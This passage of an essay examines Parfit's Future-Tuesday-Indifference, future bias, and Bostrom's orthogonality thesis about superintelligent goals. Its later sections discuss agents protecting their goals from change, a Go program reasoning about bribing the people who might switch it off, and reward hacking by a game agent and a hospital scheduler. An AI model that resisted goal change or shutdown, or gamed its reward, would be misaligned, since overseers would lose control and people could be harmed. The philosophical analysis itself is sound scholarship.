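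A defender of future bias could reasonably reject a different premise of the argument. The patient would be safe if she could bind herself on Monday to refuse Wednesday's pill, so her problem may be a lack of self-control rather than a bad preference. Podgorski adapts a case by Christian Tarsney to show that future bias can make people exploitable without risk aversion, but the simplest version involves a time machine. In that version, a demon lets his victim avoid one electric shock today by sending back a message that causes five more shocks in the past. Most people will be more confident that the patient in Parfit's hospital may rationally hope for the ten hours than that no rational person could ever be exploited in such circumstances.

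### What could make the past different?

An obvious difference between past and future pains is that we can't affect the past. But Parfit pointed out that a prisoner who knows nothing can prevent his torture this afternoon still dreads it, and is greatly relieved when it is over. A defender of caring less about past pains could reply that a general attitude needn't fit every case, and that worrying about past pains would distract us from pains we can still avoid. Parfit answered that near bias has the same excuse, because we have less time to avoid the closest pains.

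Experiments suggest that our lack of control over the past explains part of the bias. *Future bias in action* reports that, in a survey of 1,462 people, participants showed significantly less future bias when they considered scenarios in which they could affect their own past experiences. But Phillips cites findings by Latham and colleagues that people still showed the bias when they supposed that they could affect the past. If people hope for the ten hours partly out of a habit that makes sense only where they have some control, their confidence in this preference is weaker evidence that it is rational. No study seems to have asked people about Future-Tuesday-Indifference itself, so we don't know whether they would judge the man more harshly than Proximus.

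In *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?*, Caruso, Latham and Miller list the metaphysics of time among the other proposed explanations. Many people believe that time passes, so that a future pain is approaching and a past one is receding. Podgorski argues that the main theories on which time passes don't justify future bias. If only the present is real, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past is real and the future isn't, we should care more about past pains. The patient's relief would make better sense if the future were real and the past weren't, but almost no philosopher believes that.

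Podgorski also imagines a patient who can either have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel back to the Middle Ages for a two-hour one. The longer operation would be in the past, yet choosing it seems irrational. We apparently care whether we have yet to go through a pain, not whether its date is in the past or the future.

Our indifference to past suffering may not extend to other people's. Parfit imagined being an exile who hears that his dying mother will suffer terribly for months, then learns a day later that she has already suffered and died. He thought he would be almost as distressed as before, although he was completely indifferent to his own past suffering. In 2008, Eugene Caruso and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked people what would be fair pay for a task. According to *The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective*, people thought they should get significantly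 more when they imagined doing the task in the future than when they imagined having done it in the past. The difference disappeared when they imagined someone else doing it. If past pain doesn't matter, it is hard to see why a mother's past pain should matter so much.

A defender of future bias can still say that we have reason to care about future pains and not past ones, and that nothing deeper explains this. But the man who doesn't care about pains on future Tuesdays could say the same about his indifference. The defender can answer that her claim seems true to most people who think about it, and that his doesn't. This may be a good answer, but it makes the case against him depend on our reactions again.

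### Can we assess future bias at all?

Phillips proposes that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. She argues that a preference is open to rational assessment only if we could in principle work out which alternative we value more by reflecting on both. We must be able to represent everything about them relevant to the preference. For pleasures and pains, we must also be able to imagine them from the inside. Suppose someone says he would rather sit on a round square than stand on a round triangle. If nobody can imagine either, it makes no sense to call his preference irrational.

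According to Phillips, future-biased preferences are not open to assessment either. They might fail her test because, when we imagine an operation from the inside, we seem to imagine it as happening now, whether it was yesterday or will be this afternoon.

If Phillips is right that future bias is neither rational nor irrational, a critic of near bias no longer has to explain why future bias is rational. She could also tell the man who ignores his Tuesdays that the only difference is when he will suffer, without making an exception for the patient in the hospital. But she would have to accept that the patient's relief is no more rational than Timeless's gloom.

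The man might also appeal to Phillips's test in his defence, since a pain doesn't feel any different from the inside for being on a Tuesday. His critic could reply that he acts on his preference when he books the operation. Phillips thinks we can understand near bias through what people choose, without requiring them to imagine the alternatives in this way, and the same might be true of the man's indifference. However, she notes that philosophers who identify preferences with behaviour tend to criticise preferences only for conflicting with one another, and in the Constant version the man's preferences never conflict.

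## Could a highly intelligent agent have such a preference?

Even if the man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational, he might be very intelligent. Bostrom (2012) made this point in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about what artificial agents far more intelligent than any human might want. He used the example to distinguish intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense.

### The orthogonality thesis

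Bostrom thought we too readily expect other minds to want what people want. He said that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. An artificial mind could be much further from either of them, and might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

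The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal, in his sense, is much the same as a basic preference. He pictured intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, where an agent's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions:

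- A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for very complex goals.
- An agent may need some intelligence to have goals at all, because they have to be connected to the way it makes decisions.
- An intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom added in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy.

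In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe. Future-Tuesday-Indifference doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence, and it is only slightly more complex than ordinary hedonism, since the agent must also keep track of which days are Tuesdays.

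### Why Bostrom didn't count the man as a counterexample

By "intelligence" Bostrom meant something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Someone who uses the word more broadly might think that Parfit's man refutes the thesis:

1. Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational.
2. A highly intelligent agent would have no irrational preferences.
3. So no highly intelligent agent could have Future-Tuesday-Indifference.
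4. So there is at least one preference that can't go with high intelligence.

Bostrom took no stand on whether the preference is irrational. He thought a man who had it could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality", and therefore great intelligence, even if he lacked some sensitivity to objective reasons that a fully rational agent would have.

He preferred the narrower concept because he wanted to work out what different systems would do. A machine that predicts and plans very well could have enormous effects on the world, whether or not its goals are open to rational criticism. Parfit could accept this, since he never claimed that the man was bad at planning.

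### Bad ends and neglected means

It is easy to confuse the man's condition with a more familiar one. Suppose a brilliant surgeon wants to keep her licence and knows how to renew it, but forgets every year until it is almost too late. Nothing is wrong with what she wants, but she doesn't always use her intelligence to get it. Bostrom mentions this possibility in passing when he says that even a superintelligent agent might not have full instrumental rationality in every domain.

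The surgeon illustrates a gap between intelligence and complete instrumental rationality, whereas the gap for Parfit's man is between intelligence and substantive rationality, because the complaint against him is about his ends. The surgeon would be glad of a reminder, since it would help her do what she already wants, but reminding the man that the Tuesday operation will hurt more would make no difference to him. So the fact that clever people often neglect their own ends isn't evidence that a clever agent could have any end whatever.

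Intelligent people with different ends provide better evidence. Armstrong points out that eminent scientists have ranged from the very humanitarian, such as Darwin, to a few who did evil, such as Shirō Ishii. This suggests that high intelligence doesn't make people good. But false beliefs may have influenced what some of these people wanted, and presumably all of them wanted to avoid agony on every day of the week. So they are only weak evidence that intelligence is compatible with an end as strange as the man's.

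### Is the man's instrumental rationality impeccable?

Bostrom quoted the Switching version, in which the man will want to undo his own plans every week, so "impeccable" is harder to defend. Whether he fails instrumentally depends on whether we judge his choice of means at a single time or over the whole week.

The man's planning may be faultless at any single time. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent's preferences to be consistent over time. Strotz had already shown that someone who expects to change his mind can still plan well. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* likewise argues that an agent can change its goals without being instrumentally irrational. On this view, the man makes no mistake on Sunday or Tuesday, because each day he acts on the concerns he has that day.

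However, another part of Bostrom's paper suggests that the Switching version might not last in an agent that could redesign itself. He argues that agents usually have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals from change, because they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later. He calls this "goal-content integrity". On Sunday, the man would take a pill that kept him indifferent when Tuesday came, and an agent that could edit its own mind could make the same change without the pill. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rational agents will generally preserve their goals. But on Sunday the man still has Sunday's concerns, and editing his mind would serve them effectively.

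The Constant version therefore seems to suit Bostrom better, since the man's ranking never changes and he never works against himself. But if the man doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday, Parfit might not object to him, and the man would no longer illustrate a gap between intelligence and full rationality. Bostrom's best example may be Chappell's man on the experience machine, who would suffer fully on Tuesday but would stand by his choice if he knew the date.

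An artificial agent could avoid the problem in another way. A program that schedules hospital operations might have the goal of minimising patients' pain on every day except Tuesday. Its goal is stable, and the patients undoubtedly suffer on Tuesdays. It might schedule brilliantly and put all the most painful operations on that day. Most of us would call the goal absurd, though partly on moral grounds, because other people would bear the pain. Bostrom's argument requires only that such a program could exist.

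### Would a more intelligent mind see that weekdays don't matter?

Many people doubt that a superintelligent agent could keep such a goal. We can see that a pain is just as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day, so a mind far more intelligent than ours should see this too. It should also see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing at everyone's expense. It would then give up its foolish goal for a worthwhile one.

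This objection needs three premises:

- Truth: there are truths about what is worth wanting that don't depend on what anyone wants.
- Discovery: any sufficiently intelligent agent would find these truths.
- Motivation: any agent that found them would change its goals to fit them.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, identifies three similar premises about morality: moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism. He calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Parfit's example concerns prudence rather than morality, but the objection has the same structure.

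Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards moral internalism. If these views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the true figure lower. The survey shows that philosophers who accept one of the premises often reject another, though it can't show whether the premises are true.

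A follower of Hume rejects the premise about truth. But even someone who agrees with Parfit about the badness of agony can doubt the other two premises.

### Would intelligence be enough to find the truth?

The premise about discovery is most plausible if truths about what matters are like mathematical truths. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in this way, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. It doesn't claim certainty, because we don't know what these truths are or how anyone discovers them.

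The comparison with mathematics has a weakness. A mathematician who starts from inconsistent assumptions may eventually derive a contradiction and realise that something is wrong, but the man in the Constant version will never find a contradiction among his preferences, however fast he can think. For intelligence to correct him, it would have to include an ability to see directly that agony gives him a reason to avoid it, which is different from skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom allows that an agent might lack whatever faculty it needs to understand such truths and still have impeccable instrumental rationality.

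Someone could reply that it would be very strange for a mind to reason brilliantly about physics, mathematics and human psychology but have a blind spot about Tuesdays. This is a reasonable argument that a highly intelligent agent would probably notice the truth, if there is one. But people who reason well about most things sometimes have blind spots, so the argument doesn't show that every possible agent would notice.

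### Would the truth change what it wanted?

Dung replies that moral understanding doesn't guarantee moral motivation. A superintelligent agent might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics without caring what it morally ought to do. If its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would usually have no motive to adopt a better one.

Dung argues that moral internalism doesn't predict how intelligent agents will behave, although it seems to rule out a highly intelligent agent with such a preference. According to the strong form he considers, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is motivated to do it. He takes this to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Suppose a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can say that the machine never sincerely judged that killing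 was wrong, but this doesn't change what the machine does.

Parfit's man could be like this machine. He could write the best published defence of Parfit's claim that such a preference is irrational, and still book his next operation for a Tuesday. An internalist about reasons might say that he doesn't really believe his own conclusion, but that wouldn't change which day he chooses.

A critic of Dung could insist that failing to grasp a reason properly is itself a failure of intelligence. That makes the premise about discovery harder to defend. If finding the truth requires being motivated by it, we can't assume that an agent will find it just by becoming better at everything else. Otherwise, we can't assume that finding it will change the agent's goals. Either way, anyone making the objection needs a reason to think that intelligence brings the right motives.

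Bostrom also answered that, even if beliefs can motivate, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override that motivation. The philosopher John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, doubts this because he thinks a moral belief would give an agent a decisive reason to act. But a decisive reason doesn't always motivate an agent enough to act on it. For example, a smoker may believe that she has conclusive reason to quit and still light another cigarette.

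### What Parfit's example was for

People who cite Future-Tuesday-Indifference against Bostrom use it for a different purpose than Parfit did. Parfit wanted to show what rationality is, not to predict what clever agents will want. His objection to desire-based theories is stronger if a clear-headed, very clever person could be indifferent to his future Tuesdays, because ideal deliberation would then not remove the indifference.

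Parfit's claim that Future-Tuesday-Indifference is irrational does not imply that no highly intelligent agent would have it. To draw that conclusion, we would also have to assume that enough intelligence makes an agent fully rational, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis deny.

Danaher reads Parfit as saying that a rational agent couldn't seriously sustain the indifference. He suggests it may conflict with the man's other desires, with his beliefs about his future existence, or with some principle that requires concern for one's future self. He thinks anyone very skilled at prediction and planning couldn't keep it up. He also accuses Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game" by defining intelligence so that the example doesn't count.

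The charge that the man couldn't sustain his indifference is weak. His preferences on any single day are consistent, and he already knows that he will be the one who suffers. With better predictions, he would know more precisely how much Tuesday will hurt, but he doesn't care how much. A principle that required him to care would go beyond skill at prediction and planning. Danaher himself isn't sure that the example works, and suspects that we won't know whether a superintelligent agent could have this indifference until someone creates one.

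His complaint about definitions is more troubling. Bostrom can define "intelligence" as he chooses, but the more narrowly he defines it, the less we learn from his thesis about agents that are intelligent in a broader sense.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, developed a similar worry into an objection to a well-known argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do with their minds, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals.

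Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with programs that play the board game Go. Existing programs play far better than any human but aren't dangerous, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to reason about things like bribing its opponent or the people who might switch it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could think so far beyond the game would never ask whether winning at Go was worthwhile. Such a limit on its thinking seems arbitrary to them, just as Parfit thought it arbitrary to be indifferent to future pain because it will fall on a Tuesday.

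Häggström replies that an agent needs some standard by which to compare its goals. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. It still wants paperclips while it is deciding, so it will choose whichever goal would lead to more of them, which will nearly always be its present one. This may be a good explanation for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. A Go program has a motive to think about bribes because they could help it win, but it has no such motive to ask whether winning matters. For the same reason, the man who ignores his Tuesdays would refuse a pill that made him care about them.

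An agent can sometimes serve its final goal by changing it. Häggström imagines an AI whose final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy it, along with any paperclips it finds, but offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. The first AI agrees because this will result in more paperclips.

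Häggström admits that his defence is partly circular. He assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, and this assumption would be false if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. Müller and Cannon can also point out that people reflect on their goals and revise them. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems strained, since people also value friendship and knowledge for their own sake. But he also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect, and the fact that humans sometimes revise their goals doesn't show that every general intelligence would.

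*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) sides with Bostrom. It holds that intelligence serves a given goal, while asking whether the goal is worth pursuing takes wisdom, which is a separate property. But Müller and Cannon would count that ability as part of general intelligence, so renaming it doesn't settle the dispute. The paper also relies on the orthogonality thesis for this distinction, and it concedes that wisdom is currently harder to measure than intelligence. We still need to know whether a system could have all the other abilities we call intelligent without being able, or inclined, to question its goals.

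### Possible or likely?

Armstrong offers a more direct argument that such agents are possible. He starts with AIXI, a theoretical agent that would pursue whatever reward it was given about as well as any agent could. AIXI isn't computable, so nobody could build it, but we can imagine asking it to design a smaller agent that could exist in our world and pursue the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent agent could have a certain goal has to say that even AIXI would fail at this task, and that a human society would also fail after a million years, with huge resources and every incentive to succeed.

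These claims are hard to believe about Future-Tuesday-Indifference, because a programmer could describe it by giving pain on future Tuesdays a weight of zero. Armstrong's argument is not conclusive, because he deliberately leaves aside the debate about moral realism. Someone who accepts all three premises of the objection will expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to abandon the goal its designers gave it. Armstrong also says his results don't prove the thesis for agents we could actually build.

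Even if such agents are possible, they may be unlikely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that defenders of the orthogonality thesis slide from the claim that such agents are possible to the claim that they are likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. A reader who commented on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argued that someone could in principle build a machine that demonstrates the thesis, but that some combinations of intelligence and goals are much easier to build than others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states a suitably modest version of the thesis, which is that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good.

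The philosopher Peter Railton gives a reason to expect intelligence and decent goals to go together. He suggests that learning to respond to what is ethically relevant and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If so, an AI that became highly intelligent would probably acquire moral abilities in the process. Dung replies that abilities are not goals, so a system could have moral abilities without wanting to use them.

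Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis doesn't apply to large language models because they learn to continue texts written by people, which express human values as well as human knowledge. He says a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. By the same reasoning, a language model would be unlikely to acquire Future-Tuesday-Indifference, since hardly anyone has written as if future Tuesdays didn't matter, except in discussions of Parfit.

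Heylighen also argues that an intelligent agent needs values to pick out what is relevant. A game of chess has about 30<sup>60</sup> possible sequences of moves, and the real world has far more possibilities. He thinks an agent with a single overriding goal would have to search through too many of them, whereas our many values direct our attention to the few that matter. This is a better argument against the paperclip maximiser than against Parfit's man, who has ordinary concerns on six days of the week to guide his attention. It isn't decisive even against the maximiser, because Go programs pursue a single goal and play superbly without examining every possible game. Heylighen could reply that the world is much less orderly than a Go board.

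What a model learns from text may also not determine its goals. Dung notes that developers train commercial language models further with reinforcement learning, which teaches a system to get as much of some reward as it can. The reward can be almost anything, and a system's skill at pursuing it is no evidence that the reward is worth pursuing. Some programs have learned to collect points in a video game by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing as the designers intended.

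*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that people who expect disaster can't simply assume that a superintelligent agent would have only a primitive understanding of morality or of our instructions. The paper describes asking a chatbot to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, the chatbot refused. This is some evidence that AI systems can understand what people mean by a request like curing cancer. It is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do, because an agent can know the right answer without having the corresponding goal.

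Nobody is likely to build the hospital program on purpose, but one could arise by accident. Suppose a hospital trains a scheduling system by rewarding it for low pain scores, and the nurses don't record any scores on Tuesdays. The better the system is at its task, the more painful operations it will move to Tuesday. Current methods could plausibly produce a narrow system like this. Dung leaves open whether they could also produce a superintelligent agent with such a goal, because we don't know whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of real problems no matter what reward it is trained on.
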